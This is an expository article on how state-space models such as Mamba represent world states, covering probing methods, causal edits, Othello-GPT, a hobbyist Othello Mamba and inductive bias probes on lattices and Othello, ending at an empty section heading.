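# World-State and Entity Representations in State-Space Models Such as Mamba

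## What a state-space model remembers and how probes read it

A state-space model (SSM) is a neural network that reads a sequence one token at a time and carries a memory of fixed size. A token may be a word, a fragment of a word or a single move in a game. At every token, each layer of the network shrinks its memory by a linear rule and adds information from its current input. The best-known SSM for text is Mamba, which Gu and Dao introduced in *Mamba* (2023). Mamba is selective, meaning that the current token determines how much the memory keeps and how much it takes in.

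Most large language models are transformers, which keep a growing store of vectors for every earlier token and can reread any of them at each new token. Forty moves into a board game, a transformer can go back over all forty to work out where the pieces are. Mamba's memory has a fixed size and must already contain whatever a later prediction needs. Training ought therefore to push that memory towards a running summary of the situation, such as the state of the board, the contents of the boxes in a story, or the values of the variables in a program.

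There is little evidence on whether this happens in Mamba. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) still describes the interpretability of SSMs as relatively underexplored, and some of the direct experiments were done by hobbyists. The question also applies beyond small research models. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (Wang and Reid, 2026) points to NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which combines Mamba-2 layers with attention, the mechanism transformers use to reread earlier tokens.

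### The update rule

A Mamba layer splits its input into many parallel channels. In each channel it computes

h_t = A_t h_(t−1) + B_t x_t

y_t = C_t h_t

The input x_t is one number, the channel's value at token t. The recurrent state h_t is the memory the layer carries from token to token, and in the standard configuration it has 16 numbers, or cells, per channel. The transition matrix A_t multiplies the previous recurrent state. B_t holds 16 weights that set how strongly x_t enters each cell, and C_t holds 16 weights that combine the cells into the output y_t, which is also one number.

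The transition matrix is diagonal, so each cell has its own fading factor and nothing moves from one cell to another. The layer computes the factors as A_t = exp(Δ_t A), where A is a learned set of negative numbers and Δ_t is a positive step size computed at each token. The exponents are therefore negative, so every factor lies between 0 and 1. The released code stores A as minus an exponential, which keeps it negative during training.

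Gu and Dao start A at −1, −2 and so on down to −16, and start the step sizes between 0.001 and 0.1, which gives a wide range of memory spans. A cell with A = −1 and a step of 0.001 keeps 99.9% of its content per token and loses half of it in about 690 tokens. A cell with A = −16 and a step of 0.1 keeps 20% per token and has less than 1% left after three tokens.

Gu and Dao also prove a special case that makes the role of Δ_t easy to see. With a single cell per channel, A = −1 and B = 1, the update becomes

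h_t = (1 − g_t) h_(t−1) + g_t x_t

where g_t is a gate between 0 and 1. At g_t near 0 the layer skips the token and preserves its memory. At g_t near 1 it wipes the cell and writes the new value. Mamba-2 simplified the rule further: its diagonal shrank to one scalar times the identity matrix, as GoombaLab's *Mamba-3 Part 1* recounts, so that a whole group of cells fades at the same rate. That rate still depends on the input and still lies between 0 and 1, as the equations in *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) show.

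The layer computes Δ_t, B_t and C_t from the current token's vector alone, without using the previous recurrent state.

### Three places where information can sit

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) traces a token's path through one Mamba block. The block takes a vector from the block below and projects it to twice its width along two branches. One branch applies a short convolution, which blends each token with the few before it, and then the SSM update above. The other branch computes a gate. The block multiplies the two branches together, projects the product back to the original width and adds it to the input vector.

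That running vector, to which every block adds, is the residual stream. It belongs to a single token, and the next token starts with a fresh one. Only two things in a block pass from token to token: the recurrent state and the small buffer of recent inputs that the convolution needs, which covers three earlier tokens in the standard configuration. (Mamba-3, a 2026 redesign, drops the convolution.)

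The convolution buffer matters for some tasks. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained small four-layer models with and without it. Removing the convolution lowered Mamba's accuracy by 12.6 points on tracking rearrangements of three objects and by 6.8 points on parity (whether the number of ones so far is odd or even). It made no significant difference on counting the depth of nested brackets.

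Papers in this area use "hidden state" for more than one of these places. Sharma and colleagues use it for the residual vector, while Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, use it for h_t. Jiang found that a Mamba block returns its own output and the residual stream separately, and that the returned stream does not yet include that output. Anyone who stores the returned stream is therefore reading one block too early, with a relative error of 0.31 in the middle of the stack and over 0.90 at either end.

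A fact can be in the recurrent state but missing from the residual stream because the model reads the state through C_t, a set of weights computed from the current token. Suppose two cells of a channel hold 3 and 7. If the weights are (1, 0), the channel outputs 3, and the 7 stays in the state, unchanged but unavailable to later layers. A later token with weights (0, 1) would read it out. Each channel outputs only one number from its 16 cells per token, so most of the state's contents are not output at any given step.

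Wang and Reid found something close to this in a trained Mamba-2 model. They used a Jacobian lens, which ranks vocabulary words according to an internal vector's average effect on later output. The model correctly answered the prompt "The US state where the Space Needle is located shares its northern border ...", which never mentions Seattle. Seattle ranked first in the recurrent state of block 28 from the end of "Needle" to the last token. In the residual stream, it dropped out of the top 100 at every block while the model processed "its northern border", then returned to first place at the end.

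This is one chosen prompt, and another in the same paper gives the opposite result. In a question about the month whose birthstone is the emerald, "May" appeared in the residual stream but never entered the recurrent state's top 100. The paper's aggregate scores are stronger evidence. In all six families of tasks with a known intermediate concept, the lens on Mamba-2's recurrent state recovered the concept better than the lens on the residual stream, for instance 0.795 against 0.460 on arithmetic, on a scale from 0 to 1. In multi-step questions, the two readings together did better (0.679) than the recurrent state (0.557) or the residual stream (0.475) alone. An experiment that probes only the residual stream can therefore miss part of what a Mamba model holds.

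### Plenty of room, a narrow update

A small Mamba model might have a residual stream of width 512. The block doubles this to 1,024 channels with 16 cells each, so the recurrent state of one layer holds 16,384 numbers. An Othello board has 64 squares, each empty, black or white, so there are at most 3^64 boards, and specifying one takes at most log2(3^64), or about 101 bits. At 16 bits per number, the state could hold more than 2,500 boards. Decay and noise reduce this capacity, and the layer also has to store other information, but storage does not seem to be the main limit.

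Yarden and colleagues found that Mamba-2 models can fail to retain a fact even when their state has ample room for it. Each prompt named a person and then gave a synthetic phonebook, and the model had to return that person's number. Ten random digits amount to about 33 bits, and each layer of their 8-billion-parameter model has a recurrent state of 1,048,576 numbers, yet accuracy fell steadily as the phonebook grew. Putting the word "target" before the right entry more than doubled accuracy on long phonebooks. Without that word, too many layers had no signal in the token's own vector that this entry was the one to keep.

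The same limitation affects how the model tracks world states. An Othello move flips every line of enemy discs that it encloses, so the correct update depends on the current board. But within a single layer, how much the memory fades and what gets written to it don't depend on what the memory already holds. To update a stored board correctly, the model has to read the old board out through C_t and pass it up the residual stream for a higher layer to act on, or store the game in a form that makes the update simpler.

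This kind of problem is called state tracking, which means keeping the correct state of a system while reading the actions that change it. It can be defined exactly with a finite automaton, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and a table δ that gives the next state for each state and action, so that q_t = δ(q_(t−1), a_t). *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) uses the example of a light switch. The states are off and on; action 0 does nothing and action 1 flips the switch. If the light starts off, its final state is given by the parity of the number of 1s, so the sequence 0, 0, 1, 1 leaves it off. Othello can also be described as an automaton, with an enormous set of states, and so can a passage about people trading coins or a program that swaps the entries of a list.

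Mamba's update rule suits some automata well. If the light has three buttons, "on", "off" and "wait", one cell with the gated update can handle any sequence of presses. "On" opens the gate and writes 1, "off" opens it and writes 0, and "wait" keeps it shut. The flip switch is harder because each press must reverse the old value, and multiplying by a factor between 0 and 1 can shrink a number but cannot reverse it. Merrill and colleagues prove much stronger limits for stacks of layers with diagonal transitions, and later designs, including Mamba-3, loosen the rule to get around some of them.

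### Linear probes and what to compare them with

Researchers usually use a linear probe to test whether a model's activations encode a given property. They freeze the trained model, run it on many sequences and record one vector v per position at a chosen point, such as the residual stream after layer 5. Each vector gets a label from outside the model. For example, a game program can supply the label "square C4 is black". The probe computes W v + b, which gives one score per possible label, and training adjusts only W and b until the correct label tends to score highest. The researchers then measure the probe's accuracy on held-out sequences. Probing a whole board takes 64 such classifiers, one per square, with three labels each.

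The recurrent state can be probed in the same way, though it is a much longer vector. Yarden and colleagues replaced the phone numbers with 20 professions, flattened each layer's recurrent state into its 1,048,576 numbers, and trained one probe per layer to name the target person's profession from snapshots taken later in the list. They kept all snapshots from one prompt on the same side of the split between training and testing so that the probe could not score by recognising prompts. Such a probe has 21 million weights, and its raw accuracy would be hard to interpret alone, so they compared versions of the task with and without the word "target". With the word, the profession was easier to decode and could be decoded from earlier layers. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) describes another approach, in which a decoder tries to rebuild the entire input from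 the recurrent state. This measures how much text survives without testing for any particular property.

A high probe score means little without a baseline, and the simplest baseline is to always guess the most common class. *Lost in State Space* (Wagh and Singh, 2026) probed the final recurrent state of a 130-million-parameter Mamba for whether English sentences are grammatical. The probe labeled all 1,043 sentences "acceptable". Because 721 of them were, it was 69% accurate without distinguishing between the two classes, and it scored exactly zero on a correlation measure that corrects for this. Accuracy can mislead in the same way for board games, because a probe that always answers "empty" is right about most squares early in a game.

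The second comparison is with an untrained copy of the network. Training made all the difference in *Inside the Loop* (2026), where probes on an untrained looped transformer stayed within 0.008 of chance. It made almost none in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), where a probe for the drug-likeness of molecules scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on one with random weights. Recurrent models especially need this check because a fading sum of past inputs holds information about them even without training. *The Reservoir Attention Network* (2026) fed random inputs to a fixed random recurrent network, and a linear readout recovered the input from about 12 steps back almost perfectly and the input from about 18 steps back approximately. If the last dozen moves determine much of the board, a probe may read the board well from an untrained recurrent state.

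*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) also trains the probe on a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary has a random label. The model cannot encode these arbitrary labels, so any success on the control comes from the probe memorising words. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control. On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe tagged parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and scored 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. This difference in selectivity, despite nearly equal accuracy on the real task, is the main argument for keeping probes linear.

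None of these baselines reveals when a probe's target is too easy. Jiang points out that the depth of nested brackets equals the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones, so a probe can recover it from any representation that keeps running counts. Success at predicting depth therefore shows that the model counts brackets, but doesn't show whether it keeps track of which bracket is open.

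Negative results also need careful interpretation. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes a consensus that they show only that a property is not linearly decodable at the chosen point. Wagh and Singh's zero is a good example. They averaged the 16 cells of each channel before probing, which discards the differences between cells that C_t uses. Their stated channel count of 2,048 also does not match 1,536, which is twice the model's width of 768. The same procedure reached 79% on a sentiment test with two classes of nearly equal size, which would not have been possible if the memory were empty.

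### From decodable to used

Even a clean probe result shows only that an observer can extract the property, not that the model uses it. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave transformers lists that paired names with tasks and then asked for one person's task. At the last training checkpoint of a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the model chose the wrong task on 272 of 400 trials, and a probe on its activations identified the right task on 225 of those 272. Ravulapalli and Chadha show that the information may still have reached the output, because a model can pick the wrong option every time while its full set of output scores still varies with the right one.

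Testing whether a model uses the information a probe finds requires a causal intervention, in which the researcher edits an internal activation during a run and checks whether the output changes as the probe's reading predicts. For example, if a probe classifies C4 as black, the researcher edits the activation until the probe classifies it as white, then checks whether the model's next moves fit the altered board. An edit of the same size in a random direction serves as the control. An edit to the recurrent state persists through later tokens until it fades, whereas an edit to the residual stream directly affects one token and lasts only if higher layers write it into their own recurrent states.

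Activation patching is a variant that needs no probe. Sharma and colleagues ran Mamba on "Michael Jordan professionally played", then on the same words with Pelé's name instead, and then repeated the Pelé run with one internal vector copied from the Jordan run. The more the probability of "basketball" recovers, the more information about Jordan's sport that vector carries. Yarden and colleagues did this with the gates. They copied the step sizes at just the ten digits of the target number from the run with the word "target" into the run without it, and accuracy rose almost to the level of the run with the word. Copying in the reverse direction lowered accuracy. This is good evidence that the gates control what this model retrieves.

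A common procedure removes the direction that a probe found and checks whether accuracy drops, but this can leave the information in place. When Jiang removed that direction from Mamba on parity and fitted a new probe, its accuracy was 0.988, compared with 0.987 before, because the same information also lay along other directions. Jiang instead removes direction after direction until no linear probe beats chance, deletes all of them in the running model, and compares the damage with that from deleting a random set of the same size. On rearrangements of three objects, Mamba lost 97% of its accuracy above chance, against 1% for random directions. On parity, the average loss was 46% and varied widely across four training runs. In one run, parity was no longer linearly decodable at that layer after the erasure, but the model still solved the task.

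Wang and Reid's edits show that a concept can be readable in a model's output without being usable in further reasoning. Editing the recurrent state and the residual stream of Mamba-2 together pushed a chosen concept into the model's top five next words on 333 of 335 trials. But when a question required a further step from the concept, the edited models often just output the concept. For example, a model that had in effect been told that Einstein was Newton would give his first name as "Newton" instead of "Isaac". On Mamba-3, editing the recurrent state alone produced the right follow-on answer on 16 of 90 trials, and editing the residual stream as well reduced this to none. A poor result may just as easily come from a flawed edit as from a representation the model doesn't use, so a successful edit is much stronger evidence than a failed one.

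## Othello: decoding the board from a trained Mamba

In early 2024, a hobbyist developer known as alxndrTL trained Mamba on lists of moves from the board game Othello and tried to read the board from its activations. This was one of the first attempts to find a world state inside Mamba. The project followed a well-known experiment on a transformer, and its results are hard to judge without comparing them to that experiment's.

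### The game and its transcripts

Two players, black and white, play Othello on an 8×8 board. The game starts with two discs of each colour in the four centre squares, and black moves first. Each new disc must trap one or more enemy discs in an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour.

A transcript lists only the squares where the players put new discs and does not directly record captures. The four centre squares never appear in it, so 60 tokens are enough, and each appears at most once. At the start, black holds D4 and E5, and white holds D5 and E4. Suppose black opens at E3, which traps the white disc on E4 against E5 and turns it black. White answers at D3, trapping D4 against D5. Black then plays C3, which captures both D3, trapped against E3, and D4, trapped against E5. D4 has gone from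 black to white and back to black, but the transcript lists only the moves "E3, D3, C3".

No single token gives the colours of the discs, so a model must infer them from the order of the moves to predict which moves are legal.

### Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in transcripts of Othello games. They gave it neither the rules nor the layout of the board; A4 and B4 were just two entries in a vocabulary of 60. They trained one version on about 140,000 championship games and another on 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves, which contain no strategy to imitate, so the model mainly has to learn the rules.

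The version trained on random play gave an illegal move as its top prediction 0.01% of the time. The version trained on championship games did so 5.17% of the time, and an untrained copy 93.29%. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues removed every game that began with C5, one of the four possible openings, and trained a new model on 20 million of the remaining games. Its error rate on games that included that opening was 0.02%.

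They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, with an error rate of at least 20% at every layer. Probes with one hidden layer did far better on the model trained on random play, with an error of 1.7% at the seventh layer. The same kind of probe on an untrained network stayed above 25%. On the championship model the best error was 9.4%.

In the editing experiment that made the result famous, Li and colleagues took a partial game, chose one square, and adjusted the activations at the last token until the probe's output for that square changed. They repeated the adjustment at each higher layer, because later layers otherwise restored the original board. They then compared the N legal moves on the altered board with the model's N most probable moves and counted misses and false alarms. Over 1,000 cases, the unedited model averaged 2.68 errors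 against the altered board, and the edited model averaged 0.12. On another 1,000 altered boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

### Why the linear probes failed

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, traced the failure of the linear probes to the choice of labels. On the same network, a linear probe that classified each square as empty, "mine" (a disc of the player whose turn it was) or "yours" (a disc of the opponent) reached 99.6% accuracy at the best layer, while one that used black, white and empty never got above 75%. In the blog post *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda explains that one model plays both black's moves and white's, so it can use the same rule for legal moves on every turn if it represents discs as "mine" or "yours".

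The difference arises because a disc's colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let s be 1 for a disc that is "mine" and −1 for one that is "yours", and let t be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when s·t equals 1 and white when it equals −1. No weighted sum of s and t can separate the two cases, so a linear probe cannot recover the colour from them, but a probe with one hidden layer can.

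A probe can reach most of the 75% without knowing the colour of any disc. After t moves, 60 − t squares are empty, which averages about 47% of the board over a full game. A probe that knew which squares were occupied but guessed each disc's colour at random would be right on that 47% and on half of the remaining 53%, or about 73% in all. Occupancy is easy to learn because a square outside the centre is occupied if its token has appeared. Li and colleagues' linear probe on an untrained network scored 73.3% at the first layer, almost exactly this figure. Nanda and colleagues report only about 35% for their untrained baseline, but a probe that always answered "empty" would beat that, so any claim to have decoded an Othello board should be compared with the 73% instead.

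Nanda and colleagues also simplified the edits. To turn a disc from "yours" into "mine", they added the probe's "mine" direction to the residual stream at every layer, without step-by-step optimisation. Errors against the altered board fell from 2.72 to 0.10, slightly lower than the older method's 0.12. They erased discs by adding the "empty" direction, which cut errors from 2.73 to 0.02.

Under the mine/yours code, a disc that keeps its colour changes label with every move. In the opening above, the disc on E5 stays black, but its label is "yours" when white is to move and "mine" when black is. The disc on D4 changes colour on the second and third moves, and its label stays "yours". A Mamba that adopted this code would have to reverse the labels of all untouched discs at every token, which is awkward for memory cells whose values can only fade.

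Later work on transformers has strengthened the basic finding. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that even a transformer with one layer and one attention head can play Othello and encode the board linearly. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), by Yuan and Søgaard, retrained seven language models on Othello. All of them reached accuracies of up to 99% in what the paper calls unsupervised grounding, which links internal features to the board without labelled examples, and they learned highly similar board features. All seven were transformers, so these results don't show whether a model with a fixed-size memory would do the same.

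### The Othello Mamba

alxndrTL had already written mamba.py, a compact reimplementation of Mamba intended mainly for teaching. The README, which survives in Ecosyste.ms' copy of *mamba.py*, describes the code as numerically equivalent to the original and recommends a second repository, othello_mamba, as a full training example. There, users can train a Mamba from scratch, swap it for a transformer, or use Jamba, a hybrid that mixes Mamba layers with attention. The Othello project is unpublished hobby work, and its results should carry the weight of such work.

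Nathan Labenz and Jason Meaux brought those results to a wider audience in *Mamba-Palooza*, a podcast episode of 30 March 2024 about the first 90 days of research on Mamba. According to the episode's notes, the Othello Mamba learned the rules from move sequences alone and had higher board accuracy than Othello-GPT while needing less data. It took longer to train than a transformer of the same size, and its accuracy fell as the game progressed.

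The notes give no figures for any of this, so "higher board accuracy" could describe a trivial difference or one that has little to do with Mamba. Othello-GPT leaves little room for improvement. Nanda and colleagues obtained 99.6% with mine/yours labels, so a better model could gain at most 0.4 percentage points, or about a quarter of a square per board. Li and colleagues' best non-linear probe reached 98.3%, which leaves room to gain about one square per board. The gain could be large only against a linear probe with black/white labels, and much of it could then come from the labels.

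The notes also leave out whether the probes read the residual stream or the recurrent state. The recurrent state could hold information about squares that the model does not read out for the current move.

An untrained Mamba would be an especially useful baseline here. At the usual initialization, Mamba's slowest memory cells keep around 94% of their content over a 60-move game. Since no token repeats, their running sum records which squares are filled even before training. A linear probe on an untrained Mamba should therefore come close to the 73% that occupancy alone provides. It might even exceed 73%, because earlier moves fade slightly more, which gives some information about move order.

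Mamba's advantage in data is also hard to interpret, since one architecture can need fewer games than another simply because the learning rate and other settings suit it better. Ruling this out requires tuning both models. The project still had some practical influence. In *Exploring Mamba's Capabilities with Chess*, HaileyStormC lists it among the inputs used to choose the shape of a Mamba trained on chess games.

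Neither account mentions anyone editing the decoded board, as Li and colleagues did in Othello-GPT. This is the largest gap between the Mamba project and the transformer work it follows. The reported evidence fits both a memory that holds a working board and one that holds a record of moves from which a probe can reconstruct most of the board.

### A board built from local rules

Even for Othello-GPT, where the edits work, researchers disagree about how the model arrives at the board. If the model first computes the board and then picks legal moves from it, the problem splits into two simpler ones. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, reviews the evidence from probes and edits and then examines how the network carries out these steps. It finds many local rules, each covering a small part of the board, rather than the general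 procedure for updating a position that one might expect.

One such rule might be "if C3 was the last move, and D4 and E5 are both occupied, then D4 now belongs to the player who moved". This is correct in the opening above, but would be wrong if E5 held an enemy disc and no disc further along the diagonal completed the trap. The rule needs little computation because it depends only on the last move and on which squares are full, and many overlapping rules like it could offset one another's errors often enough to produce an accurate board.

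Such a finding means more for one step than for the other. Finding the legal moves from a known board is a local problem under the rules of the game. A capture consists of a new disc, a run of enemy discs in one direction, and a friendly disc at the far end. There are 960 such patterns, counting every starting square outside the centre, every direction and every possible length of run, and a move is legal if at least one fits. A network with 960 pattern detectors could do this step perfectly, so local rules are what one would expect from a correct solution to it.

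Rules of thumb are less reliable than the exact procedure for working out the board from the moves. Whether a move at C3 captures the disc on D4 depends on the colours of D4 and E5 at that moment, which depend on earlier captures, and so on back to the opening. An exact method has to follow this whole chain. Shortcuts that skip it can still be right nearly all the time on typical games, with errors concentrated in positions where the chain is long or unusual.

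Li and colleagues edited a model's activations to represent boards that no legal game can reach, and the model still played correctly. This is strong evidence that the step from board to legal moves generalises. But because the edit writes the new board directly into the activations, it doesn't test how the network computes a board from moves.

Nanda and colleagues found signs of shortcuts in the second half of the game. They compared the earliest layer at which the probe had all 64 squares right with the earliest at which the predicted legal moves were all right. From about move 30, the moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common as the game went on. The pattern held when they required only 90% of the board to be right, or only the squares that make the legal moves legal. The moves probably come first because a larger share of the empty squares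 become legal moves as the board fills up, so the network may be able to find them without the full position. Edits to the board representation after move 30 still cut the errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network seems to use both the full board and shortcuts.

Researchers are still analyzing Othello transformers in this way. In *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhang (2026) trained a transformer on a smaller 6×6 board, where it reached 99.62% accuracy on legal moves. Zhang then replaced parts of the network with sparse components, which use only a few features at a time, and lost almost no accuracy. Zhang also fitted decision trees to measure how interpretable each feature was. A short tree over a few squares is an explicit local rule. Other tests address the same dispute through behavior, by fine-tuning Othello models on new tasks to see whether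 they reuse the true board.

### Does this carry over to a recurrent model?

One of Nanda and colleagues' side results makes Mamba look like a better candidate for exact tracking. Othello-GPT's activations encode the board and also which discs the latest move flipped. At the best layer, a linear probe identified the flipped discs with an F1 score of about 97 out of 100, where both missed and false flips lower the score. The old board plus the flips gives the new board, so a recurrent program could keep the position up to date by applying the flips after every move. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer cannot do this because it would need as many layers as the game has moves, up to 60. Mamba, unlike a transformer, carries a memory from one move to the next.

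The structure of a Mamba layer removes most of this advantage. Suppose layer 3's recurrent state holds the correct board after move 20. At move 21, layer 3 can write that board to the residual stream, and layer 4 can use it to compute which discs flip and store the updated board in its own recurrent state. Layer 3's board is now out of date, because nothing passes from layer 4 back to layer 3. At move 22, layer 4 holds the current board, but its state update cannot depend on that board, so layer 5 has to compute the next flips. Each capture that depends on the previous one moves the work up one layer, and an eight-layer model runs out of layers after a few such captures.

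This argument applies to the most obvious method, and a cleverer encoding might shorten the chain. Many captures also don't depend on each other, so the model can process them at the same layer. Still, the argument suggests that training pushes Mamba, much as it pushes a transformer, to replace the exact update with shortcuts. Mamba can support these shortcuts because slow memory cells can record which squares are full, and the order of moves can be recovered from cells that fade at different rates. The local-rules interpretation therefore probably applies to the Othello Mamba too, though nobody appears to have tested it there.

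The reported fall in accuracy late in the game fits this reading, but it fits others too. It need not come from fading memory, since Othello-GPT has access to every earlier move and its board accuracy also drops towards the end of the game. Nanda and colleagues left open whether this happens because predicting legal moves no longer requires the full board or because the network has trouble computing it. Either explanation could also apply to Mamba.

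A more detailed error analysis could separate these causes. If fading memory is responsible, Mamba's errors should be mostly on squares that last changed long ago. If the chain of captures is too long for the network's depth, they should be mostly on squares that have changed hands many times, even recently. If the model doesn't need the full board, they should be mostly on squares that no longer affect any legal move. Li and colleagues did the first of these analyses for Othello-GPT and found that probes of moderate size were most accurate some time after a square last changed, and less accurate right after the change or much later, even though Othello-GPT has no fading memory.

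In both Othello-GPT studies, the researchers edited a position and checked the legal moves predicted immediately afterwards. Mamba also allows a longer test that would be much less natural in a transformer. A researcher could change D4 from white to black in the recurrent state after move 20, feed in ten more moves that are legal on both boards, and keep reading the board. If the state holds a board that the model updates in place, later captures should follow from D4 being black, and the two games should diverge as the rules require. If the model instead rebuilds the board from a stored record of moves, the edit would leave that record intact, and the original position should return within a move or two. A fair test would have to edit enough layers, since Li and colleagues saw later layers restore the original board after a change at only one.

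## Lattices and Othello: whether pre-trained models reuse the true state

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, studied how networks learn new tasks, rather than probing or editing their activations. They trained five kinds of network, including Mamba and Mamba-2, to predict the next move in a simple world. They then gave each one a little data on a new task that depends only on the state of that world, and examined how it extrapolated. If training on Othello has taught a network to rely on the board, it should treat two games that reach the same board alike, even on a new task.

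With only a hundred examples, many functions fit the data equally well, so the one a network learns depends on its built-in preferences, or inductive bias. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that no learning algorithm beats the others when averaged over all possible functions, so every learner must favour some functions over others. Vafa and colleagues start from this theorem and test whether a pre-trained network favours functions of the true state.

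### The inductive bias probe

The simplest world in the paper is a lattice, a row of positions numbered 1 to S. A walker starts at position 1, and each token moves it left (L), moves it right (R) or leaves it in place. L is illegal at position 1 and R is illegal at position S. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa described the task as a frog on a row of lily pads calling out each jump while a listener tries to work out the row.

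In their inductive bias probe, Vafa and colleagues first train a network to predict the next token in random walks of 100 moves. They then label each position 0 or 1 by coin toss and give each of 100 walks the label of the position where it ends. They fine-tune a copy of the network on these 100 examples and record its predictions for other walks. They do this 100 times, with new coin tosses and a fresh copy of the pre-trained network each time. Although it is called a probe, the method does not fit a classifier to the network's activations.

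Accuracy would be a poor measure here, because the labelled examples may not settle the right answer for a new walk. Vafa and colleagues instead compare the predictions with one another. Let φ(x) be the state that input x leads to, and m_D(x) the prediction after fine-tuning on dataset D. The two scores are

R-IB = P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′) given φ(x) = φ(x′))

D-IB = 1 − P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′) given φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

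R-IB measures whether the network gives the same answer to inputs in the same state, and D-IB measures whether it distinguishes states. Vafa and colleagues rescale both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

On a lattice with three positions, the walks "R, stay" and "R, R, L" from position 1 both end at position 2, and "R, R" ends at position 3. Over four rounds of fine-tuning, a network that tracks position might predict 1, 0, 1, 0 for each of the first two walks and 1, 1, 0, 0 for the third. The same-state walks agree in all four rounds, so the network's R-IB is 1. The different-state walks agree in two, as independent coin tosses would on average, so its D-IB is also 1. A network that always predicts 1 gets an R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of 0, while one that guesses at random gets an R-IB of 0 and a D-IB of 1.

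Both bad networks total 1. If the rescaling is linear, any network whose predictions ignore the state also totals 1, while a perfect network totals 2. The sum is therefore a convenient summary, although Vafa and colleagues do not use it.

### Five architectures on a lattice

The five networks were a plain recurrent network (RNN), an LSTM (a recurrent network with gates that control its memory), a transformer, Mamba and Mamba-2. The transformer had 12 layers and the two Mamba models had 24, which is roughly equivalent because a transformer layer contains two blocks. All were 768 wide. On a lattice with five positions, every network's top prediction was legal 100% of the time.

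The table shows the scores on that lattice. "Untrained" networks went through the same fine-tuning from random weights.

| Architecture | R-IB, untrained → pre-trained | D-IB, untrained → pre-trained | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.346 → 0.574 | 0.749 → 0.803 | 1.10 → 1.38 |
| LSTM | 0.456 → 0.782 | 0.718 → 0.921 | 1.17 → 1.70 |
| Transformer | 0.268 → 0.483 | 0.742 → 0.677 | 1.01 → 1.16 |
| Mamba | 0.260 → 0.571 | 0.771 → 0.866 | 1.03 → 1.44 |
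| Mamba-2 | 0.244 → 0.617 | 0.785 → 0.864 | 1.03 → 1.48 |

Pre-training moved both Mamba models a good way towards the true state and the transformer only slightly. The LSTM did best by a wide margin. Vafa and colleagues also plotted the scores for lattices with two, three and four positions. Scores were high with two positions and fell as positions were added, and the transformer was consistently the worst of the five models.

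The rules of the lattice suggest why length matters so much. With two or three positions, each position allows a different set of moves, so a network must represent the walker's exact position to predict the legal moves. With five, positions 2, 3 and 4 all allow the same three moves, so a network can predict the next legal moves without distinguishing among those positions.

Later predictions still depend on whether the walker is at 2 or 3, because two moves to the right take it from 3 to the end of the row but from 2 only to 4. A recurrent network has to keep this difference in its memory, whereas a transformer can recount the earlier tokens when needed. This may be why the recurrent networks did better, though Vafa and colleagues did not test this explanation.

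The lattice is also an easy test for Mamba. Since the walks contain only legal moves, the position equals 1 plus the number of R tokens minus the number of L tokens. A slowly fading memory cell can hold that difference without using the old position, so the task requires counting but not updates that depend on the current state.

### The same test on Othello

For Othello, Vafa and colleagues trained each network on 20 million games. The top predicted move was legal 99.2% of the time for the RNN, 99.6% for the LSTM and 99.9% for the other three.

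Vafa and colleagues chose the fine-tuning inputs to rule out a shortcut. In a random sample of games, two sequences that reach the same board are almost always reorderings of the same moves, so a network that tracked only which squares had been played would appear to track the full board. They therefore listed all legal ten-move openings, picked a board that many of them reach, and used every legal reordering of the moves leading to it. This produced 210 openings and 2,100 inputs, one for the position after each move.

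| Architecture | R-IB, untrained → pre-trained | D-IB, untrained → pre-trained | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.228 → 0.632 | 0.990 → 0.797 | 1.22 → 1.43 |
| LSTM | 0.438 → 0.563 | 0.681 → 0.610 | 1.12 → 1.17 |
| Transformer | 0.708 → 0.703 | 0.843 → 0.624 | 1.55 → 1.33 |
| Mamba | 0.303 → 0.682 | 0.929 → 0.728 | 1.23 → 1.41 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 → 0.653 | 0.896 → 0.694 | 1.36 → 1.35 |

Pre-training lowered D-IB in all five architectures. It also raised R-IB in the four recurrent ones, so much of the change comes from pre-trained networks giving the same answer more often, regardless of the boards. Mamba still improved overall, Mamba-2 did not change, and the transformer did better from random weights than after pre-training on 20 million games. The standard errors are mostly between 0.01 and 0.03, so the small differences between Mamba, Mamba-2 and the RNN mean little.

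Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks do not use the board as an inductive bias on new tasks. This is a little too strong for Mamba, whose pre-trained total of 1.41 is well above 1, though still far from 2. The test also uses only positions from the first ten moves, when few discs have been flipped more than once or twice. It leaves out the late game, where the board is hardest to track.

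### Boards with the same legal moves

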